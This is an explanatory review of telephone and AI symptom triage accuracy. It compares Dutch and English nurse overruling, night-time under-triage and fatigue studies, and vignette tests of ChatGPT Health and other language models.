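Dutch nurses can overrule the software's rating, and three studies have checked both the original and the changed ratings against patients' eventual diagnoses. In *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort*, researchers listened to calls from 2,023 people who rang nine out-of-hours centres between 2014 and 2016. Of these people, 285 had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina) or another life-threatening problem, such as a blood clot in the lung. The researchers counted ratings of U1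 or U2, which call for help within an hour, as urgent.

The software rated 27% of the 285 patients below that level. Nurses overruled it in 13.2% of all calls, raising the urgency in 11.0% and lowering it in 2.2%, often after asking the supervising GP. After the nurses' changes, 41 of the 285 (14%) were still rated too low. Most of these were rated U3, so they were to be helped within three hours rather than one, and five were rated U4 or U5.

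The published percentages imply that the nurses' changes moved a net 35 patients with emergencies and roughly 140 without into the urgent group. For chest pain, four unnecessary urgent responses for each additional emergency classed as urgent is a reasonable trade-off.

But roughly half of that gain came from treating more people as urgent rather than from clinical judgement, and the software's designers could have achieved that half by lowering its threshold. About 9% of the callers whom the software had rated as non-urgent had an emergency. If the nurses had upgraded the same net number of those callers at random, they would have caught about 17 emergencies rather than 35.

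Erkelens and colleagues found a similar pattern among 1,269 callers with possible strokes, half of whom turned out to have had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack. Nurses raised the urgency rating in 364 calls and lowered it in 177. Sensitivity rose from 72% to 86%, while specificity fell from 48% to 40%. The researchers accepted U3 as urgent enough for a transient ischaemic attack or minor stroke, a little more lenient than the standard for chest discomfort.

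The result was different for breathlessness. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,833 adults who rang two centres between September 2020 and August 2021. Nurses and GPs lowered 325 of the software's ratings and raised 228. Of the 305 patients with emergencies, the software rated 170 as urgent, and 165 were rated urgent after the changes. Almost half of the emergencies were therefore still rated too low, although a GP had taken part in 48% of all calls. The software had already performed poorly, giving a low rating to 13 of the 14 patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

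The table adds Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 0 for a method that separates urgent from non-urgent patients no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

| Callers' problem | Rating | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest discomfort | Software | 73% | 43% | 0.16 |
| | After overruling | 86% | 34% | 0.20 |
| Possible stroke | Software | 72% | 48% | 0.20 |
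| | After overruling | 86% | 40% | 0.26 |
| Breathlessness | Software | 56% | 61% | 0.17 |
| | After overruling | 54% | 65% | 0.19 |

By this measure, the nurses and GPs were slightly better at separating emergencies from other calls for all three problems. For chest discomfort and stroke, they also accepted more false alarms, and sensitivity rose. For breathlessness, both false alarms and sensitivity fell. The pandemic may explain part of the difference, since severe Covid-19 was the most common emergency in the breathlessness study and the centres were also handling many milder Covid-19 cases.

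All three studies share a weakness in how they measured overruling. Nurses sometimes told callers to expect a different response from the one recorded in the software, such as promising an ambulance while the record still showed U3. The final rating was unclear in about 15% of the chest discomfort calls and 20% of the stroke calls, so panels of GPs decided what it had been. The breathlessness study left out calls with an unknown final rating.

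The same protocol looks far more accurate when tested on written cases. *Aspects of triage for infants*, a review, describes a test in which 116 triage staff used the NTS on 40 invented cases of ill children. Sensitivity for high urgency was 85% and specificity was 90%, giving a Youden's index of 0.75. Some of the gap may arise because children differ from adults with chest pain, but the reference standard probably matters more. An expert panel set the correct urgency from the written symptoms, whereas the studies of real calls used diagnoses that nobody could have confirmed by telephone. Tests of AI on vignettes have the same advantage.

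### What nurses notice that a script leaves out

A nurse can use information that the software has no field for. *The telephone nursing dialogue process*, a review of research on telephone nursing, describes nurses building a mental picture of the caller from non-verbal cues and the caller's circumstances. Some touch their own body to check exactly where the caller means. When unsure, nurses ask a colleague. They asked the GP in 59% of the stroke calls, so the decision to overrule the software often involved two people.

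Nurses also have to fit callers' descriptions to the software's questions. A caller may describe a tight feeling that comes and goes when the question on the screen is whether the pain is severe. Murdoch, in *The impact of using computer decision-support software in primary care*, argues that this takes considerable skill and that a safe result depends on it. O'Cathain, Sampson and Munro (2004), in *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct*, interviewed 24 nurses from England's earlier advice line, who considered both the software and themselves essential to the decision.

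The Dutch protocol relies on this division of labour, as its publisher, Stichting NTS, explains in *Verantwoording doorgevoerde aanpassingen in versie 11.20*, which covers the January 2026 version. Triage staff can always set the urgency by hand and must always take the caller's context into account, so the editors deliberately leave contextual factors out of the scripted criteria. If the same principle applied when the researchers collected their calls, the 27% miss rate for chest discomfort is that of software designed to do only part of the job.

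A script can also come to include things once left to the nurse's judgement. The new version adds a criterion for whether a child is ill in a different way from usual. If the nurse also thinks the child looks or sounds ill, the result is U3. The protocol now covers a father's remark that "he's had fevers before, but never like this", which previously depended on the nurse to give it proper weight.

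### Why English clinicians mostly lower the urgency

In England, clinicians mostly lower the urgency that call handlers assign. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) compared handlers' primary triage with clinicians' secondary triage in 98,946 calls from 2019 and 2020. Clinicians lowered the urgency in 74% of calls, raised it in 12% and kept it the same in 15% (the figures are rounded). They lowered it in 92% of the calls that handlers had marked for care within one hour, and moved 6,238 of those calls to self-care.

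Much of this follows from which calls the clinicians received. The clearest emergencies and many minor problems never reached them, and handlers had rated 71% of the rest as needing care within one or two hours. Clinicians could raise a call in the one-hour category by only one level but lower it by five. The Dutch chest discomfort study, by contrast, included every type of outcome, and the software had put 40% of callers in the non-urgent group, where nurses could find emergencies to upgrade.

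The starting point was also more cautious in England, because the protocol has to be safe for someone without clinical training to use. A nurse who rings back can ask what the caller meant by "difficulty breathing" and learn that it was a blocked nose. The English nurse does this in a new conversation, using different software, whereas the Dutch nurse adjusts a rating during the original call. Sexton and colleagues had to match the two English packages' time limits by hand, so some small changes in urgency may come from the matching rather than the clinician.

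Symptoms also explain some of the difference between the countries. English clinicians were most likely to raise the urgency of calls about chest pain and breathlessness, and most likely to lower it for earache and dizziness. An English study of chest pain calls alone might produce results closer to those of the Dutch study.

English clinicians removed over-triage, but they also raised the urgency of some calls. They reclassified about 2% of calls as emergencies, although handlers should already have sent those patients an ambulance. Among calls that handlers had marked for care within 24 hours, clinicians moved 9% to care within two hours or sooner. The 2023 study had no information on what happened to these patients, so it is unknown whether they were in danger.

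In the team's 2025 study, which did use hospital records, downgrading led clinicians to miss more of the patients who were admitted than handlers did. Yet clinicians were better overall at separating urgent from non-urgent patients. With the two-hour cut-off and emergency department visits as the standard, Youden's index rose from about 0.08 for handlers to 0.35 for clinicians. Some of that rise is artificial, because patients tend to follow the last advice they hear, but it is larger than any improvement in the Dutch studies.

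The claim that a human makes triage safer combines two effects. A clinician may distinguish ill from well patients better than the software does, and may also change how much risk the service accepts. In the Dutch chest discomfort and stroke calls, nurses caught more emergencies mainly because they accepted more false alarms. In England, clinicians judged patients more accurately but missed more emergencies because they accepted fewer false alarms. Adding a clinician makes under-triage less likely only if the service lets that clinician err on the side of caution. Clinicians also vary widely in how cautious they are, even when they use the same software.

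### Putting fixed rules around a language model

An AI assistant normally combines the interview, the interpretation and the disposition in the same text. It has no stated threshold like the 92% oxygen reading, and it can ask questions in any order or skip them. Whether it asks enough questions is a separate problem, but a script can at least make omissions visible. Some developers have therefore put a language model in front of fixed rules.

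Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a chatbot called TriageMD around 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association guide for families. It works in three steps:

1. The patient gives an age, a sex and a main concern, and the system selects a flowchart.
2. A language model interprets each reply as yes, no, uncertain or off-topic. The system moves along the chart only after a clear yes or no.
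3. A second model turns the next box on the chart into a friendly question or a recommendation.

If no chart fits, the system tells the patient to seek medical attention. A clinician can later see every step that led to the advice, which is rarely possible with an ordinary chatbot.

The system chose the right chart for 84.7% of 2,000 opening statements. When it chose wrongly, it often confused symptoms that occur together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. Dutch nurses face the same choice, and it affects their results as well. In the chest discomfort study, the software rated 74% of callers filed under breathlessness as urgent, compared with 57% of those filed under chest pain.

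Once it had the right chart, the system handled 99.1% of 37,200 individual replies acceptably, but errors accumulate over a conversation. With five questions and independent errors, the chance of handling all five replies acceptably is 0.991⁵, or about 96%. Multiplying by the 84.7% chance of having the right chart gives an 81% chance of getting both the chart and all five replies right. The remaining conversations would not all end in bad advice, since two charts may lead to the same disposition, but the system has no way to detect or correct a mistake.

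The system handles vague answers well. When simulated patients gave vague replies that leaned towards yes or no, it treated about three-quarters of them as uncertain and asked again. But it doesn't raise the urgency when a patient can't answer, whereas the NTS does so when the type of diabetes is unknown. A father who can't tell whether his child is unusually drowsy might get the same question twice when the child needs a doctor.

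All of these patients were artificial. Four language models wrote their opening statements from the charts' own names and descriptions, which probably made it easier to match each statement to the right chart. Liu and colleagues tested whether the system followed the charts, but not whether the charts gave patients the right disposition. The system ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well behind the best. A newer model would probably read replies more accurately, but any weakness in the charts would remain.

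Stichting NTS, the Dutch publisher, plans something similar without a language model. Skipr, a Dutch health-care news site, reports that it will put the content of its protocol into an app for patients, so that the app, the GP centre and the ambulance service use the same rules. The app will give self-care advice, but a professional will always carry out the final triage.

### Adding a second assessor

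Google researchers have tested the opposite division of labour, in which an AI interviews the patient and a doctor makes the decision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, g-AMIE. g-AMIE questions the patient by text, while a second AI component checks each message and removes any personal medical advice. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft reply. A doctor reads them alongside the full transcript, edits them if necessary and decides whether to send the reply or arrange a follow-up consultation.

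In the test, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as the AI under the same restrictions, and so did early-career GPs. The AI's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the GPs. Doctors took about 40% less time to review the AI's work than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

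When doctors reviewed the AI's diagnoses, their edits did not improve the quality in 93.3% of scenarios, including 21.7% in which they made it worse. Independent doctors approved of the final decision in only half of the AI's cases, though this was still a higher share than for either group of clinicians. When the independent doctors disapproved, it was usually because the reviewer had not edited the AI's note properly.

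One common edit was to add an escalation, such as a referral to more urgent care. This resembles the Dutch nurses' upgrades and suggests that a reviewer may be more useful for checking urgency than diagnosis. But the study did not measure under-triage, and it probably understated its clinicians' ability because they were working in an unfamiliar way.

The timing of the review also matters at night. In g-AMIE, the doctor can review the case long after the interview, and until then the patient receives no personal advice. An NHS 111 handler can send an ambulance during the call and leave only the less urgent cases for a clinician to ring back. An AI intake system would need a similar rule for emergencies, because a patient with a heart attack can't wait for a doctor's review.

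A second language model would be quicker and cheaper than a doctor. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this idea in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using 300 messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. The models chose between self-care, a routine appointment, clinical review within 24–48 hours and emergency care. When two models agreed on self-care, they were usually right, but their agreement on clinical review was unreliable. Self-care was the correct answer for 48% of the messages, so agreement on it was more likely to be right anyway.

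The two researchers also acted as second assessors, changing 38% of the labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given the messages. They seem to have mostly lowered the urgency, as English clinicians do. In a separate set of messages that kept the model's labels, 40% were in the two most urgent categories, compared with 21% in the set the researchers corrected, though the two sets may have differed in other ways.

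The best of the six models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.475 on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting into all four categories. The models were small, received only a single message, and could not ask the patient questions. Zhou and Li conclude that such models could help decide which messages a clinician should read first, but should not make the decision alone.

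## Is symptom advice less safe at night?

An average under-triage rate can hide a higher one after midnight, when most alternatives to a telephone line are closed. The calls from north-west England are the most direct evidence, because Sexton and colleagues knew the time of each call and which patients went to hospital within 24 hours. Their results suggest that the advice was somewhat less safe at night. The size of the difference depends on the reference standard, and nobody has established the cause.

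### Under-triage by time of day

The table compares clinicians' odds of potential under-triage in each part of the day with their odds in the afternoon. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Time of day | Judged by hospital admission | Judged by acuity on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight–6 a.m. | 1.71 (1.32–2.21) | 1.35 (0.89–2.05) |
| 6 a.m.–noon | 1.39 (1.13–1.70) | 1.30 (0.91–1.85) |
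| Noon–6 p.m. | 1 (comparison) | 1 (comparison) |
| 6 p.m.–midnight | 1.16 (0.95–1.42) | 0.86 (0.62–1.21) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. For rare events, it is close to the ratio of the two chances. If clinicians under-triaged 1.5% of afternoon calls, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean they under-triaged about 2.5% of night calls, or about ten more in every 1,000. The confidence interval for the night figure would run from 2.0% to 3.3%.

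The difference between night and afternoon is smaller and less certain when under-triage is judged by acuity on arrival. An afternoon rate of 0.5% would become about 0.7% at night, with an interval from slightly below the afternoon rate to double it. This is compatible with no difference, but also with the admission result, since the two intervals overlap widely and only 493 patients were under-triaged by the acuity standard, a third as many as by the admission standard.

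When safety was judged by hospital admission, the odds of unsafe advice were clearly higher between 6 a.m. and noon than in the afternoon, but the evening odds were not. GP surgeries are open for most of the morning and closed for most of the evening. This pattern does not fit well with the idea that darkness or closed surgeries make advice less safe.

Sexton and colleagues adjusted these figures for the patient's age and main symptom, the provider, the individual clinician, the day of the week and the length of the call, so an increase in calls about feverish toddlers after midnight can't easily explain the result. The Danish physicians who rated recorded calls about abdominal pain also found more under-triage at night, though from only 32 cases. Because they judged the conversations themselves, their finding makes it less likely that the English result comes entirely from how hospitals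 record admissions.

### Do tired nurses take more risks?

The best-known study of fatigue in telephone nurses found a shift towards caution, although fatigue is the obvious reason to expect less safe advice at night. Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, followed 150 nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's telephone advice line, for two shifts each between 2008 and 2010. They counted a decision as conservative if the nurse sent the caller to another health professional within 12 hours. Nurses did this in 78% of the 3,948 calls analysed.

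The odds of a conservative decision rose by 20.5% for each hour since the nurse's last break. Over the average stretch between breaks, a little more than two hours, the modelled chance of such a decision rose from 75.4% to 82.0%. Time since the start of the shift made no difference. The researchers adjusted for the hour of the day, so the pattern should not be due to more serious calls at particular hours.

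Allan and colleagues interpret this as decision fatigue, a tendency to make easier choices after a series of demanding ones. Referring a caller is easier than giving detailed self-care advice, and it leaves the remaining uncertainty to someone else. In an earlier analysis of the same nurses, those who noticed more lapses in their own attention and memory also referred more callers. Such fatigue would produce over-triage, the opposite of what Sexton and colleagues found after midnight.

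Sicker callers could also explain the Scottish result. When the line was busy, the service put urgent callers through first and had nurses ring the others back later, and the study left out those later calls. A nurse who had gone two hours without a break was probably working through a busy spell, and so may have been hearing from sicker people. The study had no information on what callers said, so it cannot separate the effect of tiredness from that of more worrying calls.

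A larger Swedish study found no such drift. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, fixed their hypotheses and analysis before obtaining the data, which came from nurses on the 1177 advice line. They made two comparisons:

- Between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., nurses finishing a morning shift and nurses starting an afternoon shift took calls from the same queue. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and the second for about 35 minutes.
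- Some nurses handled at least five calls in quick succession, took a break of 8 to 40 minutes, and then handled at least five more.

In both comparisons, the more tired nurses neither gave meaningfully higher urgency ratings nor fell back more often on their own usual rating for that type of problem. In each of the four main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

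The Swedish design is the stronger of the two because chance largely decided which nurse took which call. But it leaves the small hours mostly untested, since the shift comparison took place in the afternoon, whereas Swedish night shifts last about ten hours and the same regular staff work most of them. Andersson and colleagues also measured the nurses' ratings but not whether they were correct. A sleepy nurse could underestimate some calls and overestimate others without changing her average rating.

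The idea that fatigue caused the English night-time result is therefore conjecture, and the research on nurses gives it little support. If tired clinicians simply hurried their calls, adjusting for call length should have removed part of that effect from the odds ratio. Fatigue would have to have worked in some other way, such as by making clinicians miss cues in calls of normal length.

### Sicker callers and closed doors

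The people who ring at night may differ from those who ring by day, since someone with a mild rash can wait until morning but someone with crushing chest pain rings at once. In the Swedish data, nurses gave 20.6% of calls between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m. the highest urgency rating, compared with 14.4% of other calls, and the evening and night calls lasted slightly longer. Andersson and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to a change in the nurses, because the mix of problems and the opening hours of other services also change through the day.

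A sicker group of callers can raise the under-triage rate even if the quality of triage stays the same. Suppose nurses miss one in ten of the patients who need immediate care, whatever the hour. If 14.4% of daytime callers need it, nurses under-triage 1.4% of daytime calls. If 20.6% of night callers need it, the share at night is 2.1%, which is 1.4 times as high. The English ratio was 1.71, so having sicker callers at night would by itself account for most of the increase.

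The argument has two weak points. Sexton and colleagues had already adjusted for age and main symptom, which should account for some of the difference in callers, though not for how severe the symptom was. The argument also works only if the odds refer to all callers. If they refer only to patients later admitted to hospital, having more sick callers would not by itself raise the proportion whom clinicians had missed.

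Callers do not seem sicker at night in every service. In a Dutch study of 1,421 out-of-hours calls, *Nurse telephone triage in out-of-hours GP practice*, nurses handled 27.5% of calls without involving a GP, and did so more often at night. Night callers may have had simpler problems, or nurses may have been reluctant to disturb the doctor. Such reluctance would be a safety concern, but a raw comparison by time of day cannot show which explanation is right.

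Clinicians may also recommend less urgent care at night because other services are closed. At 2 p.m., a clinician can often choose a same-day appointment for a moderately ill patient. At 2 a.m., the practical choice may be between an emergency department and waiting for the surgery to open, and a clinician who thinks the emergency department is excessive may advise waiting. This too is conjecture. The weekend figures are evidence against closed surgeries alone having this effect, because most surgeries are also closed on Saturdays and Sundays. Measured by admission, the weekend odds were about the same as on Wednesdays, and measured by acuity they were about 40% lower. However, weekend callers can reach out-of-hours centres in daylight, when a parent may be more willing to take a child out.

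Part of the night effect may come from the six-hour limit in the definition of under-triage. If a clinician decides at 1 a.m. that a patient should see a GP when the surgery opens at 8 a.m., the decision counts as non-urgent because the wait is seven hours. At 1 p.m. the same clinician might arrange for a similar patient to be seen by 6 p.m., which counts as urgent. If the doctor then admits both patients, only the night decision counts as potential under-triage, although the clinician planned the same kind of care for each.

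This would affect the admission standard more than the acuity standard, because a GP can send a patient straight to a ward. Nearly 2,000 patients in the study entered hospital without going through an emergency department. The table is consistent with this, but the evening figures fit less well. Patients who call at 9 p.m. have a longer wait for the morning surgery than those who call at 1 a.m., so evening calls should show the effect too, unless the out-of-hours centres see most of those patients the same night. Sexton and colleagues had complete records of the urgency category but not of the appointments that followed, so they could not check what each clinician had planned.

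A patient at 1 a.m. still waits the extra hours, even if the clinician sensibly planned around opening times. If the illness worsens quickly, that wait can be as dangerous as one caused by a misjudgement.

### When people ask AI about symptoms

Data on AI assistants show when people ask about their health, but not how good the answers are at different hours. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Microsoft researchers Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's Copilot from January 2026. The sample covered consumer accounts around the world, and about 22% of the conversations came from the United States.

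Software removed names and other identifying details from the conversations, and a language model summarised each one. No researcher read the conversations. A second classifier sorted them by purpose into 12 categories devised by clinicians, who also labelled a sample by hand to check the classifier. General health information was the largest category, at just over 40% of conversations. Questions about symptoms and test results made up 10.9%, according to a summary of the research by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah in *Health Check*. About a third of those concerned new or unexpected symptoms, which triage lines exist to assess.

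Symptom questions made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night than in the morning. Tolmachev and colleagues give exact figures only for emotional wellbeing, which rose from 3.4% of health conversations during the day to 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% overnight. One in seven conversations about symptoms was on behalf of someone else, such as a child, parent or partner, so the father asking about his three-year-old is not unusual.

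These figures are shares of conversations on one product, and a share can rise while the number of questions falls. If Copilot had 1,000 health conversations in an afternoon hour and 300 in an hour after midnight, then at the published rates 34 would concern emotional wellbeing in the afternoon and about 16 at night. Academic work and medical paperwork are common on desktop computers by day and less common at night, which raises the night-time share of everything else. The figures therefore support the claim that night-time use is more personal, but they do not show whether more people ask about symptoms at night.

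Costa-Gomes and colleagues recorded no outcomes and could not tell whether users went on to seek care, how they understood the replies, or whether the advice was sound. Tolmachev and colleagues suggest that people turn to AI at night because they cannot easily reach a clinician, a pharmacist, or friends and family. That is plausible, but people also have more time in the evening to think about a symptom they have had all day. The data cover a single January, when winter infections and New Year's resolutions may affect what people ask. In Microsoft's *It's About Time*, an earlier analysis of 37.5 million Copilot conversations, health was the most common topic on phones at every time of day.

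OpenAI's figures point the same way but are harder to interpret. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time. Clinic hours cover only nine of every 24, so 63% of conversations would fall outside them if use were even around the clock, or 73% if weekends also count as closed. People sleep for much of that time, so the 70% probably does reflect heavy evening use. But the figure counts questions at 6 p.m. and 3 a.m. alike, though nearly everything is shut only at 3 a.m. About two-thirds of calls to Australia's nurse line also come after hours, so the timing may have more to do with when people worry than with AI.

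Surveys have asked why people use AI for health advice more than when they use it. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A quarter had used a chatbot to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor. Speed was the most common of the eight listed reasons, at 28%, and 22% chose low cost. None of the eight was about the time of day or a closed clinic. PBS, reporting on a Gallup study, describes a minority who used AI because care was too expensive or inconvenient. Inconvenience might include the time of day, but it might equally mean a long drive or a three-week wait.

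### What changes for an AI assistant after midnight?

An AI assistant does not tire, but the research on nurses gives little reason to think this is a large advantage. The other possible causes of the night effect could also apply to software. If people who consult an assistant at night are more often seriously ill, it will give dangerous advice in a larger share of those conversations, even if it misses the same proportion of emergencies at all hours.

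Users may be less able to describe symptoms and follow advice at night. A tired parent may type a shorter description, miss a condition on the advice halfway down a long reply, or judge a rash by the light of a phone. There may be nobody else awake to point out that the child looks worse than an hour ago. This is conjecture, because the Copilot study measured what people asked about, not how well they described it.

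Mistakes may also go uncorrected for longer at night. Someone who gets poor advice at 10 a.m. can mention the symptom to a pharmacist or a colleague at lunch. Someone told at 11 p.m. to wait until morning may not speak to anyone for nine hours, and may be asleep for most of that time.

Even correct advice has to take account of which services are open. "See a doctor today" is clear at 10 a.m., but at 11.30 p.m. it could mean within half an hour or the next morning. NHS 111's dispositions avoid this ambiguity by stating a number of hours, and the service can sometimes book the appointment. An AI assistant could avoid it by giving a clock time, such as "before 5 a.m.", but to name a place to go, it would need to know where the user is and which services are open. Copilot can search live directories of health providers in the United States by specialty and location, which is useful for finding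 a doctor next week, but a father at 2 a.m. needs to know who will see his child that night.

No published study appears to have tested whether the quality of AI symptom advice varies with the time of day. A simple test would give an assistant the same cases twice, once with the time stated as 2 p.m. and once as 2 a.m., and check whether the urgency of its advice changed and whether the place it recommended would be open. This would test the software but not how people use it when tired. To study that, researchers would need real conversations from both times of day, a panel to judge the advice without knowing the hour, and hospital records for the following day. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say that linking questions, answers and outcomes remains to be done.

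## How well do AI assistants judge urgency from a complete description?

Most tests of AI triage skip the interview and use written cases that already contain the facts a nurse would ask for. Researchers tested symptom checkers, the rule-based questionnaires that came before chatbots, in much the same way. This method isolates the judgement of urgency from the skill of finding out what a patient hasn't mentioned.

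The best-known result, ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate for emergencies, comes from only four vignettes. Other researchers tested six other AI models on the same vignettes and found rates from 17% to 50%, depending on the required answer format.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added objective data such as blood tests and vital signs. The researchers made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and gender, adding barriers to care such as a lack of insurance, and having a friend or relative play the symptoms down, which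 gave 960 responses in total.

For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter:

- A: monitor at home
- B: book a doctor's appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for an emergency department now

The prompt told the AI assistant to use only the information in the message, and to choose an urgency level even if it would normally ask a question first. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. They chose a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The main error rates come from the vignettes with a single correct answer.

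Most of the errors were at the two ends of the scale. ChatGPT Health answered C in 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), and it over-triaged 64.8% of the responses about patients who could safely stay at home. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that this over-triage was often mild, such as advice to book a doctor's appointment when rest would have been enough. The over-triage rate for these patients was 34% when ChatGPT Health had objective data, such as test results, and 95% when it did not. Someone ill at home at night rarely has blood results to type in, so the higher figure is closer to ordinary use.

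In the emergencies it missed, ChatGPT Health often identified the danger but gave it too little weight. It identified an asthma patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It also identified mild diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, but still recommended care outside hospital.

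The study's other prominent number is an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7–36.6) for the effect of someone playing the symptoms down. It measures how often the advice changed, not how often it was wrong, and it applies only to vignettes with two acceptable answers. In those vignettes, the share of responses that differed from ChatGPT Health's baseline answer rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Those percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the published figure presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for repeated use of the same vignettes. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 responses fell below the lower acceptable level. The researchers found no significant effect in the vignettes with a single answer, which include the emergencies, so the odds ratio does not mean that a dismissive relative made ChatGPT Health 11.7 times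 as likely to miss an emergency.

### Four vignettes behind the headline

The 64 emergency responses concern two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis. Each patient appears in two versions, and each version has 16 variants. In the study's published *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that variants which barely affect the answer add little to the test.

The under-triage rate depends on which emergencies are counted. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses (88%) but ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32 (16%). After referees questioned the small sample, the researchers added textbook cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health triaged these correctly in all 128 responses, which brings the combined under-triage rate to 33 of 192 (17%). The researchers ran the extra test more than two weeks after the first,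 so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. That is true only if the textbook cases are excluded. One reason to exclude them is that people with obvious stroke symptoms may call an ambulance without asking a chatbot. However, the resulting 52% under-triage rate covers only two difficult emergencies and does not represent emergencies in general.

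### Changing the form of the answer

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 vignettes to six other leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic variant of each vignette and ran it twice per model in each of three formats:

- original format: the full prompt from the first study, with its choice of four letters
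- free text: the same facts rewritten as a patient's message, with no restrictions on the reply
- forced letter: the rewritten message, followed by an instruction to reply with one letter only

Two language models acted as judges and converted each free-text reply into a letter. The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes were under-triaged, with both counts where the judges disagreed. Most of the ChatGPT Health counts are calculated from published totals.

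| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, free text | Six models, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with objective data | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with objective data | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
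| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The judges scored every free-text miss as C, but the replies had told the patient to be seen the same day. When given only the asthma patient's symptoms, the models recommended urgent care or an emergency department within hours. When given only the ketoacidosis patient's symptoms, they advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not test. The four-letter scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges put same-day advice in the 24–48 hour category. NHS 111 clinicians have separate categories for care within one, two and six hours, so they could have recorded the same advice more precisely.

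Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look less safe. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, using their own asthma case, three models chose the letter for emergency care in only 10 of 75 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 75 when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

Format mattered less across all 60 vignettes. The six models were right in 82% of responses in the original format, 79% in free text and 84% when they had to answer with a letter. ChatGPT Health had scored 80% on the same basic variants, so its overall accuracy was similar to theirs.

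### Does the reply clear the models?

The format cannot fully explain ChatGPT Health's result, because other systems did better in the same format. The six models never under-triaged the asthma patient with objective data, whereas ChatGPT Health did so in 13 of 16 responses. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, put all 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors. It under-triaged the patient in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies, all of them in the versions without objective data. It over-triaged 68% of the patients who could stay at home, close to ChatGPT Health's 65%, so its better result with emergencies did not come from being much more cautious with minor problems.

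Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not retest ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. The closest match to their 17% is its record on the four basic variants, one of which it under-triaged, but four responses are too few for a comparison. That record may also overstate ChatGPT Health's accuracy, because of the 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma case, it answered only the basic one correctly.

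The 17% may make some of the other models look better than they are, too. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.6 was given all 16 variants of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants where nobody played down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight where somebody did. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. So a relative who plays down the symptoms can make a model miss a clear emergency, even though the ChatGPT Health study found no significant effect of this kind.

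It is also unclear whether the models gave the same advice in each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected new responses every time, and a model may recommend less urgent care in prose than when it answers with a letter. Patients read the prose, and at night the advice to "get seen today" could delay treatment for someone with ketoacidosis by several hours.

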